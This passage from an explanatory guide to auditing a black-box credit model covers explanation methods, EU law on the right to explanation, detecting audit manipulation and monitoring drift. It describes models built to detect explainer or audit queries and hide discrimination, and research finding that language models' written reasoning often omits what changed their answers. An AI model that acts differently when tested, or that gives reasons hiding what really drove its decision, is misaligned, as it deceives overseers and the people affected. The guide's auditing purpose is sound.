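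| Average (Shapley value) | −25 | −35 |

The two values add up to −60, the difference between 580 and 640. Two features need four scores, but 20 features have more than a million combinations, so the software scores only a sample. It also usually compares the applicant with several reference cases. Kernel SHAP, the version for black boxes, needs about 20,900 queries at its default settings for 20 features and ten reference cases, which would cost more than €10,000 for one decision.

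A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. The tester lowers the applicant's debt in steps of €500 and keeps everything else the same. The score is 597 at €7,500 and 602 at €7,000, so the lender can tell the applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their debt had been €2,000 lower. That took four queries and cost €2. A similar search shows that an extra €6,000 of income would also have been enough. Searching across several features at once takes more queries, but usually far fewer than LIME or SHAP. The method also works if the supplier returns only approvals and refusals.

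| Method | Result | New queries in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy when one feature is shuffled | 80,000 for 20 features |
| Partial dependence | Curve of the average score against one feature | 5,000 per feature |
| Global surrogate | Simple model that imitates the black box | None |
| LIME | Simple formula that holds near one case | 5,000 per decision |
| Kernel SHAP | Points gained or lost through each feature | About 20,900 per decision |
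| Counterfactual | Change that reverses the decision | 4 for the debt search |

### Where these methods mislead

Most of these methods change features one at a time or in arbitrary combinations, which causes problems when the features are related. Suppose the application form asks for both annual income and monthly take-home pay. If the analyst shuffles either column alone, the model can still use the other, so accuracy barely falls. Both columns then get low permutation importance scores, even if income matters more than anything else. Shuffling the two columns together solves that problem. But shuffling, like changing one field in a paired test, can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years.

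Related features also limit what an explanation can show about discrimination. In the earlier example of a model that relied on time at address, an accurate explanation of why a member of group B was refused would refer to their address history but not to their group.

Different methods, or one method with different settings, can give different reasons for the same decision. If the reference borrower in the SHAP example also had debts of €9,000, the reference score would be 615. Income would then account for all 35 missing points and debt for none. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that leading methods often disagree and that practitioners tend to resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. The lender should fix the method, reference group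 and settings before it sees any explanations, or its staff can choose whichever reason is easiest to defend.

LIME can also give different explanations for the same decision, because it draws its altered copies at random. If debt is the main reason in 13 of 20 runs and the number of credit cards in the other seven, the reason given in an applicant's letter depends partly on chance. More queries make the explanation more stable but the testing more expensive. Fixing the random numbers makes the software repeat the same answer every time, but this only hides how much the answer depends on the random draw.

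Even a faithful and stable explanation doesn't show whether the decision was right. When a model refuses an applicant, SHAP divides the shortfall in their score among the inputs in the same way whether they would have repaid or defaulted. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an argument by three researchers in Germany that this limit is built into the mathematics of the most popular methods. A loan officer therefore needs other evidence to override a score, such as a new job too recent to appear in the data.

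### Giving a discriminatory model harmless explanations

A supplier can also manipulate the explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender but appeared to rely on something harmless.

The trick exploits the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart, and put it in front of two models:

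- If the input looks real, use the discriminatory model.
- If the input looks artificial, use a harmless model.

Real applicants therefore get discriminatory decisions, while the explanations mostly describe the harmless model. In one case from the COMPAS data on reoffending, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, race had a weight of zero, and the 0.42 went to an irrelevant feature the researchers had invented.

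They tested the attack on COMPAS, data about crime in 1,994 US communities, and the German Credit data. Against LIME, the harmless feature became the most important one in every held-out case for the first two data sets and in 91% of cases for German Credit. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. With one harmless feature, it stopped race or gender from appearing as the most important feature in 84% of COMPAS cases, 85% of German Credit cases and all of the community cases. When the harmless model used two features, the success rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the communities, because SHAP's contributions must add up to the full difference in output and so tend to spread over several features.

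The models that fooled LIME made the same decisions on real cases as the original discriminatory model 100% of the time. The models that fooled SHAP did so 91% of the time on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on the community data, because the detector sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial.

The attack depends on how well the detector works, and later defences use this kind of comparison to expose manipulation by the supplier. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks for anomalies by comparing the model's output on each artificial case with its outputs on similar cases. One of its algorithms uses these anomalies to detect an attack, and another uses them to make the explanation more faithful. In its experiments, the defence detected the manipulation and recovered the features that really mattered. The defence worked more easily for SHAP than for LIME,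 because SHAP's artificial cases are more realistic. According to the paper, the necessary queries may be expensive when a supplier charges for them.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack, using both LIME and SHAP. Using both makes some sense because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so agreement between the two does not rule out manipulation.

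The lender can protect itself more simply by comparing approval rates on genuine past applications. This would have exposed the manipulated models, because they still discriminated against real people. A paired test that changes only an applicant's sex would probably have caught them too, because both versions of the application look real. The lender should therefore never accept a supplier's SHAP chart as evidence that a model is fair. A supplier might also detect the test itself and change the model's predictions, but that is a separate problem of confirming which model is being tested.

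### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

If the lender uses a general language model, it can ask the model to explain a refusal. This takes one query, and the answer will be fluent and specific. But the answer may not match the computation that led to the decision, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text, by choosing likely words.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning written before the answer mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the written reasoning likewise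 left out the race or gender signal that had changed the decision.

Both measurements date from 2025 and concern models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to the lender's model. The lender can measure the rate for its own model by taking pairs of applications in which changing one feature reliably reverses the decision over repeated runs, and counting how often the written reasons include that feature. If raising the debt from €5,000 to €15,000 turns approvals into refusals in 100 pairs, but the reasons include debt in only 60, the lender can't send those reasons to applicants unchecked. A written reason is still useful as a suggestion to test. If the written reason is a short employment history, the lender can lengthen the history and see whether the decision changes.

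### What the law gives a refused applicant

In the leading EU case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, the firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

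In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, so that they can contest the decision. The right to an explanation applies even when the system is complex.

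A court-appointed expert had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and other people's scores over a year for comparison. But the judges said that sending someone a complex formula, or a description of every step, does not meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

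If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

Under the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the duty in this case fell on the supplier of the score, not the phone company. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. A score could therefore count as an automated decision if a lender's officers almost never approve anyone below 600, even though a person signs each refusal. If the lender's own system refuses people automatically, the lender must also explain that decision to them.

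On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against the credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026) that SCHUFA had already sent each claimant a list of scores with a risk rating for each type of data. The court held that, where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must also explain how it arrived at those ratings and weighed them against each other, and that it cannot refuse by citing business secrecy in general terms. SCHUFA nevertheless won the appeals, and a lower court in Dresden must now check whether each score was decisive. SCHUFA is already replacing the disputed scoring model, but Hubrig argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) against dismissing the rulings as outdated.

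The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for making unlawful automated decisions and giving insufficient information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Two other EU laws give similar rights:

| Law | When it applies | Who must explain | What they must explain |
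|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes a decisive score | Whoever controls that processing, which may be the supplier | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
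| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects someone, who considers the effect harmful | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The new consumer credit rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles. They may matter most to the lender because they cover its refusals even when a loan officer makes a real choice. A refused consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

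Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which may know much less about the model than the supplier. The article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the article does not apply where the GDPR right to explanation does. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter more in recruitment, where a manager may see a ranking before rejecting someone but not rely on it so heavily that the ranking counts as the decision.

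It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Going by the wording of Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated copy of the Act's timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Article 111 exemption for systems already on sale before December 2027 also applies to it. Read together, the two provisions leave Article 86 with very little to apply to for now. The joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, which IAPP says will cover transparency, may clarify how the rights under the two laws fit together.

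From December 2027, deployers will also have to tell people when a listed high-risk system has helped to make a decision about them. RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, lists this duty under Article 26. Without that notice, few people would know that they could ask for an explanation. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

### Whether queries alone can produce a lawful answer

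The strongest black-box explanation is a tested counterfactual. The lender changed the debt to €7,000 and the same version of the model returned 602, so the lender can report this as a fact in its letter. LIME and SHAP provide weaker support. A LIME formula only approximates the model near one case, so a letter based on a poor approximation would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of describing a procedure other than the one it applied.

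A counterfactual can be true and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose the supplier looks up each applicant at a credit bureau, and the bureau has wrongly recorded a missed phone bill that lowers the applicant's score by 40 points. The lender can vary only the fields it sends, so it would correctly tell the applicant that €2,000 less debt would have been enough. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debt, when correcting the record would have raised the score to 620. The explanation would also not meet the Court of Justice's requirement to say which personal data the system used.

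Some lawyers doubt that any of these tools can satisfy the law. SmarterArticles reports that the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also reports that a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so. BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. No set of queries about one applicant could reveal such breaches, though the article's wording does not clearly require an explanation to reveal them.

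On the present case law, a lender could probably meet the standard with a tested counterfactual if it also knows all the data behind the score and can describe in plain words how the model uses them. It has to get the second part from the supplier. For each score, the contract should require:

- every item of personal data that the model used, including data the supplier looked up, with its source
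- the main reasons for the score, how the supplier generates them, and what reference group it uses
- permission to run altered copies of a real application, at a price that makes explanations affordable
- access to the model version that made the decision, for as long as an applicant may contest it
- help with requests in time for the GDPR's normal one-month deadline, and delivery of any claimed trade secrets to the authority or court

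The lender should test the supplier's reasons before passing them on. If the supplier names high debt as the main reason for a refusal, lowering the debt should raise the score. In a sample of 200 refusals, the lender can change the named feature, then one the supplier did not name, and compare the effects on the score. If the unnamed feature often has the larger effect, the supplier's reasons do not describe the model the lender is using.

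The letter can be short. It would list the data used and their sources, give the score of 580 and the cut-off of 600, and state that debt and income lowered the score most. It would add that the model would have approved the application with €2,000 less debt or €6,000 more income, if nothing else had changed. It should not promise approval next time, because the applicant's other details or the model may have changed by then.

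## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

A model that passed a lender's tests may behave differently in use, either because the supplier answered the test queries differently from ordinary ones or because the model has changed since. There is far more evidence of models changing than of suppliers cheating their customers, but the lender can check for both at little expense.

### How few answers a supplier would have to alter

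A supplier that recognises test queries can leave its model alone and change a few of the answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, worked out the minimum number for a test of selection rates:

- Altered answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × number of test cases in the smaller group

In a group of 200, changing one answer moves the selection rate by half a percentage point. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, changing two answers can therefore hide a one-point gap.

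The same arithmetic works for true positive rates. The lender measured a gap of 10 points against a limit of five, and group B has 700 borrowers who repaid, so the supplier would have to approve 35 more of them. This is harder if the lender has kept outcomes and group labels to itself. But suppose the supplier guesses the groups correctly from names and addresses, and approves refused members of group B at random. Of the 400 it refused, 175 repaid, so about 80 extra approvals would include the necessary 35. The measured gap would fall to five points, the impact ratio would rise to 0.92, and overall accuracy would drop only from 80.25% to 80%. By changing 2% of its answers, the supplier would have brought the measured figures within all three targets.

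### Ways to catch altered answers

The tester can include queries whose true answers it already knows, for example because it has sent the same cases to the supplier's public service. Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one of these queries exposes the supplier:

- Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × altered answers ÷ all answers)^*k*

Here *k* is the number of known-answer queries, and *q* is the probability that the supplier fails to recognise one. If the supplier recognises none of them (*q* = 1) and alters 80 of 4,000 answers, the lender needs 150 randomly chosen queries for a 95% chance of detection. It needs far fewer if it chooses queries whose answers the supplier has most reason to alter. If all the known-answer queries concern members of group B whom the live model refuses, the supplier would alter one in five of the answers, and 14 queries would be enough.

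Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that hides which cases count:

1. The tester and the supplier agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The supplier runs its model on all of them and sends the tester a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The tester secretly chooses the cases that count. To fetch one answer, it sends an encrypted list with a one in that answer's position and zeros elsewhere. The supplier combines the list with its whole table of answers without being able to read it, and only the tester can decrypt the result.
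4. The tester calculates the gap from the answers it fetched.

The supplier can no longer adjust only the cases that count. In an experiment with credit-card data, where 6,750 of 13,500 candidate cases counted, a supplier tried to hide half the gap between men and women. With 50 known-answer queries, the chance of detection rose from 20% in an ordinary test to 36%. The chance rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in a hate-speech data set where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

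These gains depend on the supplier being cautious. For the credit-card data, the calculation assumes that the supplier removes the whole gap, which takes 152 altered answers. By the same formulas, a supplier that accepted a roughly even chance of passing would alter about 75, and its risk of detection would return to about 20%. The supplier could also make its answers fair across all the candidates and still treat real applicants differently.

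Another defence is to compare the supplier's answers with outcomes that only the tester knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) treats a supplier as suspect if its answers contain more errors than a good model should make. The tester must keep the outcomes private, because a supplier that knows them can pick answers that look both fair and accurate. Even with private outcomes, suppliers in the paper's experiments could typically hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Sending more queries eliminated this room for manipulation on one easy task, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling, but not on the harder ones. Predicting loan repayment is also hard, so 80 false answers barely affect the lender's accuracy figure.

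Several lenders that buy the same model could also pool their results. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe a system in which each tester shares only the number of cases and favourable outputs in each group. A dishonest tester could invent counts to help the supplier, so the system gives less weight to testers whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In the experiments, no clearly unfair model passed, even when 49% of the testers were dishonest. Pooling gives small lenders a larger sample, but the method assumes that the supplier doesn't alter its answers to test queries.

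Cryptographic proofs can offer stronger guarantees. With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *FairZK* (2025) produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *OATH* (2024) extends such proofs to the answers a model gives in live use, which is closer to what a lender needs. But a valid proof can still rest on poor assumptions, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses. For instance, if the supplier chooses the data used in the proof, the proof may be weak evidence of how fairly the model treats the lender's applicants.

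| Defence | What the supplier has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer queries | Answer queries | A few altered answers may escape |
| Private outcomes | Answer queries | Large gaps can stay hidden when outcomes are hard to predict |
| Hidden choice of cases | Score extra cases and run the retrieval software | The supplier knows all the candidates |
| Pooled counts | Answer several testers' queries | Assumes honest answers |
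| Cryptographic proof | Build and run a proof system for its model | Depends on the data and assumptions behind the proof |

### How likely a supplier is to cheat a paying customer

The best-documented cases involve regulators and researchers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public advertisement library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. This was cheaper than vetting all its advertisers.

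A supplier has less reason to deceive a lender. False answers would probably breach the contract, and the lender will eventually see which borrowers default. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company caught fooling a monitoring system would suffer more reputational damage than one that merely failed to disclose an update. But the supplier wants the sale, defaults may take two years to appear, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Deliberate cheating therefore seems unlikely, but still likely enough to justify an inexpensive check. Innocent differences are more plausible. For example, the supplier's test service might run last year's version or handle empty fields differently.

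The simplest precaution is to test through the ordinary production channel. The lender uses its normal account and format, and sends test cases in random order among live applications over several weeks, so the supplier can't easily tell which queries are tests. This won't work if every query appears on a real person's credit record, or if the live service rejects altered applications.

In that case, the lender can take 200 applications that the live service has just scored and send the same records to the test service. The sample should include plenty of refused applicants from group B. At €0.50 per score, this costs €100. If all 200 pairs of scores match, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such applications would get different scores from the two services. A supplier determined to cheat could recognise the repeated records and return the stored scores, but the check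 would reveal an honest mistake.

### How models change after a test

Suppliers have many ordinary reasons to change a model. They retrain it on newer data, correct faults, or store its weights with fewer digits to save money, a technique called quantisation. Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

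In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to the problem. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime, so by June GPT-4 was doing little better than chance. It had stopped working through the problem step by step and called almost every number composite. The versions were separately dated, so neither had been secretly swapped for the other, but the results show buyers that a newer version can be worse at a particular task.

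Later research looked for changes that suppliers had not announced. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial services that offered versions of Meta's Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the published weights, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. The test can't show why, and the cause could be a harmless technical choice.

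Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes (about 0.86 per service per year), 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the four companies they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

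The problem also affects other kinds of model. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2022 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested. A supplier could also switch models on purpose. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model, then replaces it with a more accurate but possibly unfair one. The lender can detect such a switch in the same way it detects an honest update.

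Results can also change while the model stays the same, for example if more applicants come from group B. If the lender redesigns its application form and more people leave the income field empty, the model will receive inputs that were rare in the test.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

An ordinary credit model gives the same score to the same record every time, so the lender can save the scores from its test and run the same records again later. Any difference means something has changed. The records must include everything the model uses. If the supplier looks up applicants at a credit bureau, a score may change when the person's file does, even if the model has not.

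If the supplier returns only approvals and refusals, the lender should choose cases close to the cut-off, where a small change in the model is most likely to reverse a decision. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method searches for "border inputs", where a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the output, and detects changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only the model's text output.

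Language models also vary from run to run without any change. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The lender therefore has to ask whether the outputs from two dates differ by more than chance would explain. A permutation test does this in four steps:

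1. Run the same inputs several times on each date.
2. Measure the difference between the two sets of outputs.
3. Mix the outputs together, divide them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Count how often the random division produces a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose a model approves the same borderline application in nine of ten runs in January and three of ten in March. If the 20 answers were divided at random between the two months, a difference at least that large would occur about 2% of the time, so the model has probably changed. With four approvals in March instead of three, the figure would be nearly 6%, and the lender would need to test more runs or more applications.

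Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare free-text answers by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. If the model has not changed, answers from different dates should match about as well as answers from the same date. With 25 questions and about ten answers to each, their test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time, and each check of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the service, but it also needs about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, which the buyer of a closed model does not have.

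Chauvin and colleagues' method is much cheaper than Gao, Liang and Guestrin's because it uses probabilities instead of text. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace returned these probabilities. A lender that uses a language model should ask for these probabilities in the contract, for the same reason it asks a credit-scoring supplier for unrounded scores.

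### A monitoring routine

The lender can combine three kinds of checks:

- **Fixed cases, every week.** The lender re-runs 100 saved applications, including some with empty fields, and compares the scores. This costs €2,600 a year. If a change affects 3% of the kinds of applicants in the set, the first run afterwards has a 95% chance of catching it.
- **Live selection rates, continuously.** The lender counts applications and approvals in each group. It should also track typical incomes, ages and the share of empty fields.
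- **Outcomes, every quarter.** The lender compares the share of borrowers who have defaulted with the model's predictions, by group and score band. Since its definition of default covers two years, it can start with an earlier sign, such as a missed payment in the first six months, if past loans show that this predicts default about equally well in both groups.

The last check can't replace the original test of true positive rates, because it leaves out refused applicants. A model that starts refusing good borrowers in group B could even improve the default figures.

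Comparing the checks helps locate the cause. If the fixed cases get new scores, the model or its settings have changed. If their scores stay the same but live approval rates shift, the applicants have probably changed, or the lender's own software is sending the data differently. The model may also have changed only for a kind of applicant that the fixed set leaves out.

### Repeated looks without more false alarms

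Testing each month's figures separately raises the risk of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups does. If the risk is 5% each month, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 46%. A Bonferroni correction solves this problem, but it means real changes take longer to detect.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that the lender can check after every applicant. It works like a series of bets by an imaginary sceptic who thinks that the gap between the groups is too large. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each pair of applicants, one from each group:

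- New stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (A's result − B's result − permitted gap))

A result is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The sceptic must set the bet before seeing the pair. If the gap is within the permitted limit, the bets do not make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the lender checks the stake. To watch for a gap in either direction, the lender runs two series of bets and raises the alarm when either stake reaches 40.

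Suppose the supplier changes how the model treats an empty "employer" field but keeps the same version number. The approval rate stays at 74% in group A but drops from 60% to 49% in group B. The lender permits a gap of 15 points, which is roughly where the impact ratio would reach 0.80. Since it is watching only for a disadvantage to group B, it uses one series of bets. With a constant bet of 0.2, each pair changes the stake as follows:

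| Decisions on the pair | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A approved, B refused | 1.17 |
| Both approved or both refused | 0.97 |
| A refused, B approved | 0.77 |

If the model approves only A in the first pair, both in the second, only A in the third and only B in the fourth, the stake goes from 1 to 1.17, 1.13, 1.33 and then 1.02, which means very little. In 300 typical pairs, the model approves only A in 113, approves only B in 38 and treats both alike in 149. The stake is then 1.17^113 × 0.77^38 × 0.97^149, or about 26, which is high enough to raise the alarm. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, a quarter of them from group B, collecting 300 pairs takes about five weeks.

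The weekly run of fixed cases would have caught the change within days if the set included applications without an employer. Otherwise, the live test would have been the lender's first warning. A smaller change would take much longer to detect, because halving the distance between the true gap and the limit roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

A constant bet slowly loses money while the gap is acceptable, which delays a later alarm, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet after each pair based on earlier results. In their experiments, which included data on credit defaults, the method almost always detected unfairness sooner than ordinary tests with the same rate of false alarms. Repeating ordinary tests without a correction was occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%.

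A lender that compares several pairs of groups needs a higher threshold. With five comparisons, the simplest rule is to raise the alarm when any stake reaches 100 instead of 20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that combining the stakes can raise the alarm sooner when many groups are affected. For example, if all five stakes have reached 2, their product is 32, which is above 20, although none is near 100. Multiplying is safe only if no applicant counts in more than one comparison. It also works poorly when a single group is affected, because losses on the other bets pull the product down. The paper therefore combines multiplication with averaging. An alarm based on combined stakes does not identify the affected group, so the lender has to look at each one.

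### When to repeat the full test

A sequential alarm or a changed score tells the lender that something is different, but not whether the model still meets its targets. The lender should write down in advance which events require it to repeat the full test:

- The supplier gives notice of a new version, as the contract should require, or the version number changes without notice.
- A fixed case gets a different score and the supplier can't show that the cause is harmless.
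- The supplier changes a data source, a setting or its treatment of missing values.
- The lender changes its cut-off, its application form, the type of loan or the way its officers use the score.
- The live test raises an alarm.
- The mix of applicants moves outside a range the lender has set, for example if group B's share rises from 25% to 35%.
- Default rates in a score band differ from the predictions by more than the tolerance.
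- Complaints, a regulator or another customer point to a fault that the original test did not cover.
- A year has passed since the last full test.

After some events, such as an urgent security repair reported by the supplier, the lender can start with a quicker check. It can re-run the records of all 4,000 past borrowers for €2,000 and compare the scores with the saved ones. If no scores have changed, it can reasonably put off the rest of the test. If many have, it can send the affected types of application to a loan officer until it has new results. For a yearly re-test, the lender should add more recent loans, because the original borrowers resemble current applicants less each year and the supplier has already seen their records.

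## Deciding on the results and keeping the records EU law requires

Once the lender has its results, its credit committee has to decide whether to use the model. It should agree on the decision rule in advance, when it sets the targets.

### Three outcomes for each target

A target is met if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the permitted range, missed if the whole interval lies outside it, and undecided if the interval crosses the limit.

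The lender uses the model as planned only if it meets every target. If it misses none but some are undecided, the committee may allow limited use, provided the measured figure for each undecided target meets that target. This permission must end on a fixed date unless new data settle the question. This way, the lender doesn't reject a good model only because one group is too small to give a clear result.

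At the planned cut-off of 600, the results for accuracy and the impact ratio are inconclusive, and the model misses its target for true positive rates. The lender therefore can't use the model as planned, but has other options.

| Option | When it can help | What the lender has to check |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | A target is undecided and more cases exist | The final number of cases, fixed in advance so that nobody stops at a lucky moment |
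| New cut-off | The gap changes with the cut-off | Every target, on borrowers who played no part in choosing the cut-off |
| Narrower use | The model does badly on one type of loan or applicant | Every target for the remaining uses, and how the excluded applicants fare |
| Human review | Officers have information that the model lacks | The officers' final decisions, by group |
| Fix by the supplier | Someone has found the cause, such as an error in handling empty fields | Every target, on the new version |
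| Rejection | Nothing else works at an acceptable cost | Whether the process that stays in use is any better |

The last check is easy to forget. If the old scorecard has a 13-point gap in true positive rates and the new model has a 10-point gap, rejecting the new model keeps the process with the wider gap in use. That doesn't justify accepting a model that misses its target, but it is a reason to look for another supplier quickly.

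### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the lender lowers the cut-off from 600 to 585 for everyone. The true positive rate rises to 90% in group A and 84% in group B, and the false positive rate rises to 40% and 35%.

| Measure | Target | Cut-off 600 | Cut-off 585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | At least 80% | 80.25% (79.0 to 81.5), undecided | 82.6% (81.4 to 83.8), met |
| Impact ratio | At least 0.80 | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.86), undecided | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.91), met |
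| Gap in true positive rates | At most 5 points | 10 points (6.5 to 13.5), missed | 6 points (3 to 9), undecided |
| Cost of errors | None | €1.81 million | €2.08 million |

The model now approves 183 more borrowers who repaid and 90 more who defaulted. Accuracy improves because it counts both kinds of error equally. But each default costs the lender €5,000 and each lost customer only €1,000, so the change adds €450,000 in losses from defaults and gains €183,000 in profit. The 90 defaulters also end up with debts they can't repay. Approving everybody would shrink the gap to zero, so the gap alone is not enough to judge a lower cut-off.

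These results are also too favourable, because the lender chose the 585 cut-off after looking at the same 4,000 borrowers. Suppose the true gap is 7.5 points at two different cut-offs, but chance makes it look like 6 points at one and 9 at the other. The lender will pick the cut-off that shows 6 and believe it has found an improvement. The confidence interval doesn't allow for this selection, so the lender needs to test the cut-off on fresh data. It could have held back half of its borrowers, chosen the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other, but the interval would then have been about ±4.2 points instead of ±3. It can now wait for its 2025 loans, whose two-year outcomes become known during 2027.

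More data may not produce the answer the lender wants. If the true gap is 6 points, a large enough sample will change the result from "undecided" to "missed". If the true rates are 90% and 87%, the lender would need about 4,000 repayers in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points, but it has 700 in group B.

### Adding human review

At a cut-off of 585, the measured gap of 6 points is above the limit, so the committee's rule doesn't allow even limited use. The lender could instead automatically approve applicants who score 585 or above and send everyone else to a loan officer. Of the 4,000 past borrowers, 907 scored below 585, of whom 352 repaid and 555 defaulted.

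The lender can test this before it goes live by having officers who never handled the 907 applications decide them again. The officers don't know the outcomes, but they see bank statements that the model doesn't receive. If they approve half of the good borrowers in each group and 50 of the defaulters, the true positive rates rise to 95% and 92%, a gap of 3 points with an interval of 0.8 to 5.2. The measured gap now meets its target, though the result is still narrowly undecided. Accuracy and the impact ratio still meet their targets.

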